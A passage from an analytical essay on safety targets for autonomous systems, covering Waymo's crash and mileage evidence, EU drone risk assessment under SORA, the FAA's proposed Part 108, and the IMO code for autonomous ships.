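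The school bus problem was harder to fix. Austin's school district listed 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing a stopped bus, including one with a student still in the road. At least five happened after Waymo said it had corrected the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

In January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the NTSB's preliminary findings. The worker's error is an example of the harm that supervisors can add, which is *e* in the mower calculation. The article also describes a crash in Santa Monica, where a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a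 child who had crossed quickly between stopped vehicles. She reported minor injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three robotaxis had entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over similar incidents and resumed them after making corrections. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its robotaxis can handle such situations. Waymo must now meet a higher standard of evidence to drive on freeways, but it can still operate on surface streets.

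The crash figures exclude freeways, so the ban doesn't contradict them. Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't have changed an injury rate even if the figures included freeways. But they matter under a standard of careful and competent driving, because a person who drove into a closed construction zone would fail that standard even without hitting anyone. A car can therefore crash much less often than the average driver and still drive incompetently in particular situations.

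The number of incidents will also grow with the fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated the necessary mileage in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The mower's rule of 3 divided by the limit applies here too, since the chance of driving *n* miles without a death at a rate of *r* deaths per mile is about e^(−*rn*), or 5% when *rn* is about 3. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives

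*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drives this far without a death has therefore shown with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average driver by this measure.

Waymo was about 4 million miles short of this distance at the end of June 2026 and has almost certainly passed it since. It had driven over 220 million miles by March, according to Quartz (2026), so it was adding about 50 million miles every three months.

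But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of them, so any of its three crashes in the most severe category may have been fatal. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method counts any crash in which another vehicle or person touches its car, whoever is at fault. With one death instead of none, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

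The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues' data give a closer benchmark of about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo was in no more than one, we could say with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, but two or three would be too many to support that conclusion.

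Waymo therefore hasn't yet driven enough miles to show a statistically significant result for deaths, as the company itself says. The large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, because many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is weaker evidence, because the company ran the test itself and a simulation can leave out conditions that would cause a real car to make mistakes.

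A stricter target would take much longer to verify. The table assumes no deaths and a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in spring 2026.

| Target | Miles without a death | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as the average driver | 275 million | 1.4 years |
| Twice as safe | 550 million | 2.8 years |
| Five times as safe | 1.4 billion | 7 years |
| A hundred times as safe | 27.5 billion | 138 years |

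A fleet whose true death rate is half the target would still have a 78% chance of at least one death over the required distance, and so of failing the test. If a regulator demanded this proof before launch, it would also be almost impossible to collect, because the miles have to come from cars on the road. Regulators therefore have to base approval on tests, simulation and less severe crashes, and check the death rate later.

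Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether each software version is "safe enough" before releasing it, and that its crash statistics don't establish this. Those statistics combine many versions, so a dangerous fault in the newest one could go unnoticed among millions of miles driven by older ones.

### How much safety people demand

Surveys suggest that matching the average driver wouldn't satisfy most people. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some people judged self-driving vehicles and others judged human-driven ones. The self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about one hundredth of the current one.

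Waymo's injury crash rate is about 5.6 times lower than the human benchmark, and its serious crash rate is about 19 times lower. Waymo would therefore meet the four-to-five-times threshold for injuries, but Liu and colleagues asked about deaths.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan examined the reasons for such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021 as *How safe is safe enough?* One reason was a general distrust of algorithms. Another was that people tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that is 10% safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving.

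This weakens the surveys as a guide to regulation. Most drivers can't be much safer than the typical driver, so part of the demand for extra safety comes from people overrating their own driving. Some people do drive more carefully, however, and a car only slightly safer than the average driver would put them at greater risk than driving themselves. They have good reason not to buy one, but that doesn't justify a law that keeps it from a drunk or exhausted driver.

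### Reasons for a stricter target

Thieme and colleagues report that 30 specialists discussed this question in Dublin in 2022. The specialists raised three problems with requiring autonomous systems to be only as safe as current ones: there was too little data to compare the two, new kinds of failure could go unnoticed, and the target could waste an opportunity to make systems much safer.

Waymo's mileage has since weakened the objection about data, at least for injuries on city streets, but the concern about new failures remains. An autonomous fleet might have fewer accidents each day but a greater potential for catastrophe, for example if someone hacked thousands of cars at once. A lower target for everyday crashes would do little to prevent such a catastrophe. A regulator would need a separate limit on large accidents, or stricter assurance for shared software and remote connections.

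The third objection is partly about incentives. A company that already meets a minimum standard has less reason to spend money on making its cars safer, although the standard doesn't stop it from doing so. Regulators could raise the minimum as the technology improves.

Lack of consent alone can't justify a stricter safety target for robotaxis than for human drivers. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose to be near a robotaxi, but they don't choose to share the street with human drivers either. The consent argument is stronger when a company tests an unproven system for its own profit and other people bear the risk.

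The harm may also shift towards pedestrians, as in Koopman and Widen's hypothetical city. Waymo's figures show no such shift, since injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93% and those with cyclists by 86%. Teoh and colleagues' smaller sample had three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether the rate was higher or lower than for human drivers. A separate limit for each group would address uneven harm more directly than a lower overall target.

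### The cost of waiting

A stricter target can also lead to more deaths if it delays cars that are already safer than human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good* (RAND, 2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled the effects of releasing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release generally saved more lives, and in some scenarios waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades. Waymo cites the study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

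Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and automated cars would do a tenth of its driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, so a five-year wait would mean 2,000 more deaths. In Kalra and Groves' model, the cars keep improving after release, so releasing them early doesn't mean giving up later gains.

The case for early release therefore depends largely on whether it could slow later progress. The best argument that it could is that an early crash might damage public trust. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, Uber's in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco, were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. If an early crash led to a five-year suspension when the cars would have been 80% safer, the same country would lose 16,000 lives. Early release would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such a suspension by less than 1 in 8.

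Nobody knows how large that chance is, and it probably depends on more than the crash rate. Cruise lost its permits partly because regulators said it hadn't told them about the dragging, so being open with regulators may protect trust better than a stricter safety threshold. Kalra and Groves' argument also assumes that the cars really are safer at release, which the public can't check without good data.

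Regulators can allow driverless cars early on some roads and wait on others. California lets Waymo carry passengers on surface streets, where its crash record is strong, while Waymo gathers evidence for freeways with specialists behind the wheel. People on surface streets get the benefit now, and construction workers on freeways aren't exposed to a problem that Waymo has yet to fix.

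## Drone rules that follow the risk of the flight

California treats the same Waymo cars differently on surface streets and on freeways, because the risk depends on where they drive. European drone rules start from the same idea. The operator estimates how much harm a crash could do along the planned route, and the requirements depend on that estimate. The drone's level of autonomy affects them only slightly.

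Drone rules based on the risk of each flight challenge the pairing principle. If regulators can assess that risk directly, they may have little reason to look at autonomy at all.

### Open, specific and certified flights

The EU's drone regulation, 2019/947, sorts flights into three categories. Flights in the open category are low-risk and need neither an authorisation nor a declaration beforehand, according to *Regulation 2019/947*, a summary of the law. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay below 120 metres and normally remain within the pilot's sight.

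Specific flights exceed those limits, and the operator usually needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority. Certified flights include those that carry people and those that carry dangerous goods posing a high risk to bystanders. Their rules resemble those for crewed aircraft.

The EU regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene" (EUR-Lex, 2025). A drone that takes off, flies its route and lands by itself is therefore not legally autonomous if a pilot could take over, even if that pilot is not watching the flight.

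Pilots of flights in the open category must be able to keep control of the drone except in cases such as a lost radio link, so an operator who wants autonomous operation has to use one of the other two categories. This is a crude version of the pairing principle, because removing the pilot's ability to intervene adds an assurance requirement, prior approval, even for a light drone over an empty field.

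### How SORA rates a flight

Some flights in the specific category match a scenario that regulators have already assessed. For the rest, operators can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) sets out the latest version. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it with some changes in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

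SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the limit is one per 10 million hours where pilots mainly keep themselves apart, and one per billion hours where air traffic control separates aircraft. These limits are meant to make drones no more dangerous to other people than crewed aviation. The target is the same for every flight, with or without a pilot.

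The operator first finds the ground risk class, from 1 to 10. It depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density beneath the flight area and the buffer around it. Measures such as a parachute can lower the class. The operator then finds the air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft.

Together, the two classes determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which ranges from I to VI. The SAIL applies to the whole operation, unlike a safety integrity level (SIL), which applies to a single function. Under EASA's guidance, each class in effect sets a minimum SAIL, and the higher of the two applies.

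| Minimum SAIL | Ground risk class after mitigation | Air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 or 2 | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | None |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | None |
| VI | 7 | d |

An operation with a ground risk class above 7 belongs in the certified category.

The higher the SAIL, the less often the operation is allowed to lose control. EASA defines loss of control as a situation that no contingency procedure can handle, or whose outcome "highly relies on providence". A drone that falls out of the sky has lost control even if it lands harmlessly, but one that drifts off course and returns by itself has not.

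### One drone over fields and over a town

A survey drone 2 metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres per second (67 mph), might use the same software to fly a programmed route over remote farmland one day and over a town of houses and small apartment blocks the next. On both days it flies out of the pilot's sight, with no parachute or other measure to reduce the ground risk.

| | Over farmland | Over the town |
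|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Fewer than 5 | 500 to 5,000 |
| Ground risk class | 3 | 6 |
| Air risk class (assumed) | b | c |
| SAIL | II | V |
| Implied limit on loss of control | Once in 100 hours | Once in 100,000 hours |
| Evidence for the drone's design | The designer's statement may be enough | A type certificate from EASA |

The air risk class is higher over the town because SORA assumes more low-flying aircraft there. The higher class doesn't affect the SAIL in this example, since a ground risk class of 6 leads to SAIL V whether the air risk class is a, b or c.

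Figures in EASA's guidance imply limits on the rate of loss of control for a given SAIL, although EASA says the SAIL itself is not a number. For SAIL II, for example, a designer can use 300 hours of testing without a loss of control as evidence. By the rule of three, that shows with 95% confidence that the rate of loss of control is below one in 100 hours.

These limits meet the risk target if a loss of control kills someone at most once in 10,000 times over farmland and at most once in 10 times over the town. The town's limit is a thousand times stricter because the town can have a thousand times as many people per square kilometre. In the mower calculation, the machine's limit tightened because a supervisor left.

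### What the higher level adds

SORA has 17 operational safety objectives, which cover maintenance, crew training, the radio link, bad weather and other matters. The SAIL determines how robustly the operator must meet each one. Robustness combines integrity (how well a measure reduces risk) with assurance (how certain anyone can be that it does). The lower of the two determines the overall level, so an excellent maintenance programme with no evidence that it works has low robustness.

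Over farmland, the operator doesn't have to show compliance with six of the 17 objectives. Ten others apply at low robustness, and the one on operational procedures applies at medium. Over the town, 15 apply at high robustness and the other two at medium.

At low assurance, the applicant mostly declares that the requirement is met. At medium, the applicant must provide supporting evidence, and at high, the authority or a body it appoints checks the claim. EASA also becomes more involved in the design as the SAIL rises. It must issue a design verification report for SAIL IV. For SAIL V and VI, it must issue a type certificate, the approval that crewed aircraft types need.

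The approvals partly make up for the limits of testing. Ten drones that each fly eight hours a day would complete the 300 hours for SAIL II in four days. The same fleet would need about ten years to fly the 300,000 hours required to demonstrate the SAIL V rate. EASA doesn't consider this kind of evidence feasible from SAIL IV upwards.

Mitigation can lower the level a lot. If most people in the town are indoors and the drone couldn't break through a roof, the ground risk class falls from 6 to 5. A parachute of medium robustness lowers it to 4 because, like the fence around the mower, it reduces the harm a failure can do. The flight is then SAIL IV, or SAIL III if the operator can also show that the air risk is only b. The rules allow a SAIL III operation to lose control a hundred times as often as a SAIL V operation, because a crash is less likely to kill anyone.

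A low SAIL can also make a requirement stricter. The operator has to consider the land the drone could reach in three minutes at top speed, which for this one means 5.4 km from the flight area. If an average of 2,000 people per square kilometre live there and the operator can't count on buildings to protect them, the farmland flight needs medium containment. This means that no single failure may take the drone beyond its buffer zone. One way to meet the requirement is a separate system that ends the flight at the boundary. The SAIL V drone needs only low containment in the same surroundings because it should lose control far less often.

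### Where automation changes the result

The operator never enters a level of automation into SORA's tables. If a pilot steered the survey drone by hand, the flight would still be SAIL II over farmland and SAIL V over the town. Automation matters in a few other places, but not always in the direction the pairing principle suggests.

One of the 17 objectives requires automatic protection against pilots who push the drone beyond its safe speed or structural limits. EASA waives it if the operator shows that the pilot is not in the loop, so over the town, a fully automated drone has to meet one fewer objective than a piloted one. This is reasonable because the pilot has no access to the controls and so can't misuse them. Taking the pilot out of the loop removes part of *e* in the mower calculation, the harm that supervisors cause.

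Another rule has the opposite effect at SAIL II, where the designer normally doesn't have to show that the drone's systems are safe and reliable. But if the designer has little experience with novel or complex features in the design, they must explain in writing how it limits the hazards from probable failures. New flight software could easily qualify. The requirement depends on inexperience, though, so it might apply to an unusual piloted drone but not to an automated one with a long record.

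Under SORA, flying within sight of the pilot, or of observers who warn the pilot about other aircraft, can also lower the air risk by one class, though never to class a. It removes the need for a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft and helps the drone keep clear of them.

The town flight with the parachute and the sheltered population has a ground risk class of 4. With observers, the air risk drops from c to b and the flight is SAIL III. Without them, it is SAIL IV, so the permitted rate of loss of control is ten times lower, EASA has to verify the design, and the drone needs detect-and-avoid of medium robustness. An autonomous drone couldn't use observers to avoid these stricter requirements, because EASA's definition of a flight with observers requires the pilot to have direct control at all times.

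The method applies the pairing principle here even though it doesn't measure autonomy. Removing the people who catch errors raises both the integrity and assurance requirements, while the risk target stays the same. But the effect depends on the other risks. Without the parachute and the sheltering, the town flight is SAIL V with or without observers.

SORA's figures also rely on a human pilot. In EASA's example, a SAIL III operation is allowed to lose control about once in 1,000 hours, but faults in the drone and its external systems are allowed to cause this only once in 10,000 hours. The stricter limit comes from the traditional assumption that technical faults cause 10% of losses of control. The other 90% covers everything else, including pilot error.

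That division is doubtful for a drone without a pilot. Removing the pilot eliminates some human errors, which could leave more room for technical faults. But it also means that no pilot can step in when something goes wrong, and that software makes decisions the pilot used to make. A designer who kept the 10% assumption could set a limit on the drone's faults that is too strict or too loose.

### Separate scales for automation and AI

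In 2023, JARUS published a separate method for evaluating automation. The method has six levels, from manual operation to full automation, and applies them to individual functions of a drone. The survey drone might navigate by itself but leave the pilot to avoid other aircraft, a difference that a single level for the whole drone would hide. The levels help designers and authorities describe who does what, but they aren't used to determine the SAIL.

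EASA has a separate scale for AI across aviation. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works with a person as a team, and Level 3 AI acts largely or entirely by itself. If a drone has to make an emergency landing, a Level 1 system might highlight flat ground on the pilot's screen. A Level 2 system might choose a site and share the landing with the pilot, and a Level 3 system would choose the site and land the drone by itself.

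EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers the first two AI levels. It includes objectives for the quality of training data, the conditions in which the system should work and the explanations given to users. The objectives that apply depend on the AI level and on how serious a failure would be. This avoids heavy requirements for a highly automated function that can't hurt anyone, as does the military matrix that combines autonomy with severity.

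In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI and invited comments into early 2026. The proposal would turn much of this guidance into formal specifications, and EASA planned a second one to apply them to particular parts of aviation. Autonomous drone operation, where nobody can intervene, would fall under Level 3, which has the least developed guidance.

### The American proposal

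In the United States, operators currently need case-by-case waivers for most drone flights beyond their sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed replacing these waivers with general rules that take a "unified, risk-based approach" in August 2025, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). The main part of the proposal, Part 108, covers the flights themselves.

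The FAA missed the deadline of 1 February 2026 that a presidential order had set for the final rule, the trade site DroneXL (2026) reports. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, says the FAA sent the rule on 10 July to the White House office that reviews regulations, but its contents were not yet public. The rule was still under review when the think tank CSIS published *Beyond Line of Sight* later in the summer.

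Under the 2025 proposal, simpler operations would need a permit and more complex ones a certificate. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains in *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* that a certificate would allow larger aircraft, larger fleets and more freedom to fly over people. In return, the operator would need further safety procedures and a training programme. As in SORA, these requirements depend mainly on the harm a flight could cause.

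Under the proposal, automated flight would be normal, and people would give the drone simple commands, such as a change of route, instead of steering it by hand. The operator would appoint a supervisor responsible for all its flights and coordinators to oversee them. Neither role would require a traditional drone pilot's licence. The proposal therefore treats automation more as a condition of approval than as a reason for extra scrutiny. The FAA could have changed any of this in the final rule.

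The most contested part would give drones the right of way over some crewed aircraft, mainly those that don't broadcast their position. DroneXL describes this as reversing a basic rule of the air. Drone designers would no longer have the difficult task of detecting aircraft that send no signal, but the pilot of a small plane would have to spot a drone that might be only a metre or two across. In the terms of the mower example, the rule relies on a high catch rate from a pilot who isn't supervising the drone and may not know it is there.

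### Should risk replace autonomy?

SORA suggests an alternative to the pairing principle: requirements should follow the harm an operation can do, and autonomy should count only where it changes the likelihood or severity of that harm.

EASA assigns a ground risk class of 1 to a drone that weighs up to 250 grams and flies no faster than 25 metres per second, even over a town, as long as it avoids crowds. A 15-metre drone over the same town has a class of at least 8. Unless the operator can lower that class, the flight belongs in the certified category, however skilled the pilot is. A rule based on autonomy alone would set stricter requirements for the small drone if it flew itself and the large one had a pilot.

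As with the robot vacuum cleaner, the pairing principle can still hold despite this objection if we compare only the same drone over the same town before and after its pilot loses the ability to intervene.

A supporter of SORA could reply that a separate rule about autonomy is unnecessary because the limit on loss of control covers the whole operation. If removing the pilot causes more crashes, the operation will exceed that limit.

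The reply is correct in theory, but it relies on someone noticing the change. Suppose a company flies at SAIL III and its pilots rescue nine out of ten flights that would otherwise lose control. It has completed the recommended 3,000 test hours without a loss of control. The company then removes the pilots' ability to intervene, and the true rate of loss of control rises tenfold. The drone, the town and the airspace are the same, so the SAIL is still III.

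EASA's guidance should catch this, because the test hours count only if the crew followed the same procedures and training as in the authorised operation. The company would need new evidence for flights without intervention. But at SAIL III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement about the design, so a mistaken belief that the software can replace the pilot could go unchallenged. A change in autonomy is a useful warning that the old evidence may no longer apply, even if it doesn't determine the new requirement.

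Autonomy also makes larger fleets practical, because a few people could oversee many drones that fly themselves, while one pilot per drone would be expensive. SORA's target applies to each flight hour, so a thousand drones that each fly 2,000 hours a year could meet it and still cause up to two deaths a year. EASA recommends looking for shared faults when several drones fly in relation to each other, as in a light show, but the hourly target stays the same. The American proposal would go further by requiring a certificate for larger fleets. To limit total deaths, a regulator would also need a target for the whole fleet.

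## Ship rules that ask for the same safety without a crew

SORA applies the same numerical limit on deaths to every drone flight. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, also keeps its safety target the same with or without people at the controls, but it defines that target by comparison with existing ships instead of a number. Under its new code, an autonomous ship should be as safe as a conventional one.

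### Degrees of autonomy and modes of operation

IMO's *Autonomous shipping* explains that in 2021 IMO reviewed how its existing treaties might apply to more automated ships. The review used four degrees of autonomy.

| Degree | Who runs the ship | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seafarers, with some automated functions | Yes |
| 2 | Operators in another location | Yes, and they can take over |
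| 3 | Operators in another location | No |
| 4 | The ship's own software | No |

Other bodies have since added their own scales. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) reports that full autonomy is degree 4 on the IMO's scale, level 5 on a British industry scale and level 6 on the scale of Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships.

The new code, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, describes a ship by its modes of operation instead of a numbered degree of autonomy. Each mode specifies whether software or a person performs each function, who supervises it and where they are. A container ship's crew could steer it out of port, software could navigate on the open sea, and an operator ashore could take over near the next port. A regulator can't base a requirement on such a ship's overall level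 of autonomy, but can ask what changes when software takes over one function from a person.

The Code's definition of "autonomous" gives the integral claim a little support. A process is autonomous only if its makers have designed and verified it to decide on actions without human intervention under specified conditions. An unverified steering system wouldn't qualify, even if it steered a ship alone for a month. But verification only means showing that a system meets its technical requirements, and the definition doesn't require those to include safety.

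### A voluntary code, with a binding one planned for 2032

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its meeting of 13–22 May 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

That date has already slipped. IACS, the association of ship classification societies, reported a plan to adopt the binding version in the first half of 2026 (IACS, 2023). In December 2024, the committee moved the date to 2032 (IACS, 2026). IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations at the May 2026 meeting called even the new timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

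The Code covers cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety* (2026). It does not cover warships. Before the binding version, governments will submit data on how the voluntary one works in practice.

### From goals to equipment

Existing ship rules assume that people are on board to do the work. They still apply to autonomous ships, and the Code addresses what they don't cover. Its first two parts deal with general matters such as approval and human oversight. For each area of operation, the third part sets a goal, functional requirements that serve the goal, and expected performances that show whether a ship meets each requirement.

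For fire, the goal is that safety systems and equipment work effectively. One functional requirement is a means to detect, confirm and locate a fire, and one expected performance is that detection and confirmation should be independent. A designer could meet this by pairing a heat sensor with a camera, or by some other method.

Anyone seeking approval for a ship must also give the national authority a risk assessment. IMO calls for more independent layers of protection when the risk is higher, and for more detailed documentation when the ship is more complex, novel or risky. Autonomy is not itself one of these three factors, although it can affect all of them. A simple, well-tested autonomous function could therefore need less evidence than a complicated new remote-control system.

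The assessment is based on a "concept of operations", a document that covers how people and machines divide the work, among other things. If that division changes, the relevant part of the assessment has to be repeated. IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre that is approved to control one ship and then takes on a second. This requirement addresses a weakness of SORA, under which a drone company could remove its pilots' ability to intervene without changing the SAIL. Taking the crew off a ship changes the concept of operations, so it should prompt a new assessment.

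The Code raises the assurance requirement. An autonomous ship needs a certificate on top of its ordinary ones, and a remote operations centre needs one for each ship it controls. Simulation can support full-scale tests but shouldn't replace them.

### As safe as which ship?

Under IMO's standard, an autonomous ship must match the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship" but doesn't have to exceed it, much as under the GAMAB rule for trains. The Code sets no failure rates, but a constant target still allows fewer machine errors once nobody is there to catch them. Autonomous ships get no privilege over conventional ones, whereas the American drone proposal would give drones the right of way over some crewed aircraft.

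It is less clear which conventional ship should be the benchmark. Rajabally and Wylie, in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, cite European figures for 2014 to 2021 showing that the human element influenced 81.1% of the factors that contributed to accidents. A crewless ship that only matched the actual record of conventional ships could therefore have as many accidents as ships with tired or careless crews, while matching a well-run ship would be harder. Accident statistics leave out the accidents that crews prevented, and Rajabally and Wylie expect automation to bring new and poorly understood causes of accidents, so the figure doesn't mean that automation would prevent 81% of them.

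They also consider equivalence less demanding than the British practice of reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a cheap thermal camera would prevent a tenth of an autonomous ship's collisions. British practice would require the camera, but equivalence wouldn't if the ship was already as safe as a conventional one. The Code goes beyond equivalence in one respect, which is that designers should eliminate hazards wherever possible.

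Equivalence is also hard to prove. If crewed ships of some type had one serious collision every 200 ship-years, an autonomous fleet would need about 600 ship-years without one to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe, which would take ten ships 60 years.

### A master who may be ashore

Under the Code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board, but should otherwise be on the ship. Taken literally, this rule would require a master to board a crewless ship that had just rescued someone from the sea, because the rescued person would be on board. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those international rules require of seafarers.

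IMO expects the people managing a ship to be always able and prepared to take over its autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". In the mower calculation, this means assuming a very high *p*. That assumption is more plausible at sea than it was in Tempe. Two ships six nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 15 knots each, have 12 minutes before they meet, although a large ship needs some of that time to turn.

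An operator who has watched an empty ocean for days may be no more alert than Uber's operator was. The Code addresses this only in general terms, with watchkeeping duties that should "maintain operational attentiveness". Even an alert operator can't help if the connection fails. The ship should then enter a fallback state if necessary, but it can't pull over like a car, and in deep water it may not be able to anchor.

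In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of a late draft of the Code, Friedman (2026) argues that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. The contradiction is smaller for individual functions, because software can choose a course by itself while an operator watches and can override it. But a ship at degree 4, the highest degree of autonomy, would not comply with the Code if nobody could override it. At that level, IMO limits autonomy instead of setting a stricter safety target.

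### A fire with nobody on board

A crew far from land has to fight its own fires. If a ship has no crew, equipment and people ashore have to do each of the crew's tasks.

| What the crew does | What the uncrewed ship needs |
|---|---|
| Smells smoke or sees flames | Timely detection in every space with a fire risk |
| Goes to check an alarm | A way to confirm the fire that is independent of the detector |
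| Finds the source | Equipment that locates it |
| Chooses and starts an extinguishing system | Individual control of every system from a control station |
| Feels whether the next compartment is getting hot | Monitoring of smoke and of temperatures in adjacent spaces |
| Briefs firefighters who arrive from outside | A way to send them data and talk to them |

The right-hand column comes from the IMO. Nothing in it substitutes for a firefighting team with a hose, so the fixed systems have to put out more fires by themselves. If the fire is in a compartment that helps control the ship, the ship must also stay under control or enter a fallback state.

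Some hazards disappear when a ship has no crew. Smoke can't choke anyone, and nobody starts a fire by cooking or smoking. Many ships can fight an engine room fire by flooding the room with carbon dioxide, which would suffocate anyone inside. A crew has to get everyone out first, but an empty ship can release the gas as soon as the fire is confirmed. British rules for small unmanned workboats reflect such differences. Rajabally and Wylie note that the rules waive some general requirements, such as those for machinery space fans, and forbid appliances with flames.

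These hazards return whenever someone comes aboard. Technicians need a way to isolate the extinguishing system before they enter a compartment, and the system should give a warning before it activates. The ship may also have to carry people it has rescued, so designers can't assume it will always be empty.

Removing the crew also removes crew deaths, so a fleet's total deaths could fall even if it killed more people on other vessels. This resembles the shift in deaths towards pedestrians in Koopman and Widen's hypothetical city. The Code says that ships should coexist without negatively affecting each other, which counts against shifting deaths this way, but it sets no separate limit on the risk to people on other vessels.

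### How classification societies treat supervision

Classification societies set technical standards for ships, and governments can authorise them to issue certificates under the Code. Rajabally and Wylie compare several societies' guidelines, which differ on whether less supervision should mean stricter treatment.

The American Bureau of Shipping comes closest to the pairing principle. It puts each function in a low, medium or high risk category, based on how dangerous a failure would be and how people supervise the function. It assumes the risk is higher when supervisors are ashore instead of on board, and when they check periodically or on demand instead of continuously. This scheme resembles the US military's software matrix and has the same weakness, because it classifies supervision by its form rather than by how well it works. A distracted officer on the bridge could catch fewer errors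 than an attentive operator ashore.

Lloyd's Register's 2017 code for unmanned systems grades a system by how its failure would affect people, and the grade determines how much verification the system needs. Less supervision would raise the requirements only if it made the consequences of a failure worse. Rajabally and Wylie point out that the code gives no specific criteria for choosing a grade, so two assessors could treat the absence of a crew differently.

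The Norwegian society DNV covers remote and autonomous operation together and, unlike the others in the comparison, recommends a dedicated analysis of human-factors risks. Its consultancy arm developed RBAT, a risk assessment tool, for the European Maritime Safety Agency, and the Code lists it among possible methods. Users of RBAT divide a voyage into individual control actions and identify how each could go wrong. When carbon dioxide is used to fight a fire, for example, releasing it too early could kill a technician, and releasing it too late could let the fire spread. Users then weigh the worst outcome against the effectiveness of the remaining safeguards, so they don't have to guess how often software will fail.

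### Evidence for an AI lookout

On a crewed ship, an officer watches for other vessels and judges whether they are on a collision course. Barker and colleagues, of a British safety consultancy, describe how to support a safety case when AI does this job. They base their method on a 2024 technical report, IEC TR 5469, which extends the approach of IEC 61508 to AI.

The report classifies AI in two ways. The first is its role. At level A2, AI is part of a safety-relevant system but can't make decisions automatically, while at level A1 it can. The second is how well engineers can assure it:

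- **Class 1:** existing safety standards are enough.
- **Class 2:** engineers need additional methods, which they can identify.
- **Class 3:** no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

Barker and colleagues advise against relying on Class 3 AI alone for safety. A developer could move the AI into a lower class by stopping it from learning at sea, having a simpler system check its decisions, or adding a safe fallback.

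In a hypothetical example, a neural network identifies objects in camera images. The network falls into Class 2 because it doesn't learn during the voyage and the ship also has radar. If the ship acts on the results without human approval, the AI is at level A1. The developer then has to specify which objects, weather and sea areas the training images must cover, write rules for labelling them and have independent people check the labels. To support a claim that the ship can avoid fishing boats in fog, the safety case would need evidence that the images included such boats, as well as tests at sea.

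Barker and colleagues argue that moving from A2 to A1 requires a higher safety target and more rigorous evidence, because fewer people outside the system can reduce the risk. This applies the pairing principle to one AI function. The AI needs higher integrity and assurance, but the safety expected of the whole ship does not rise. They recommend starting with close supervision in limited conditions, then relaxing the supervision and the limits as evidence accumulates.

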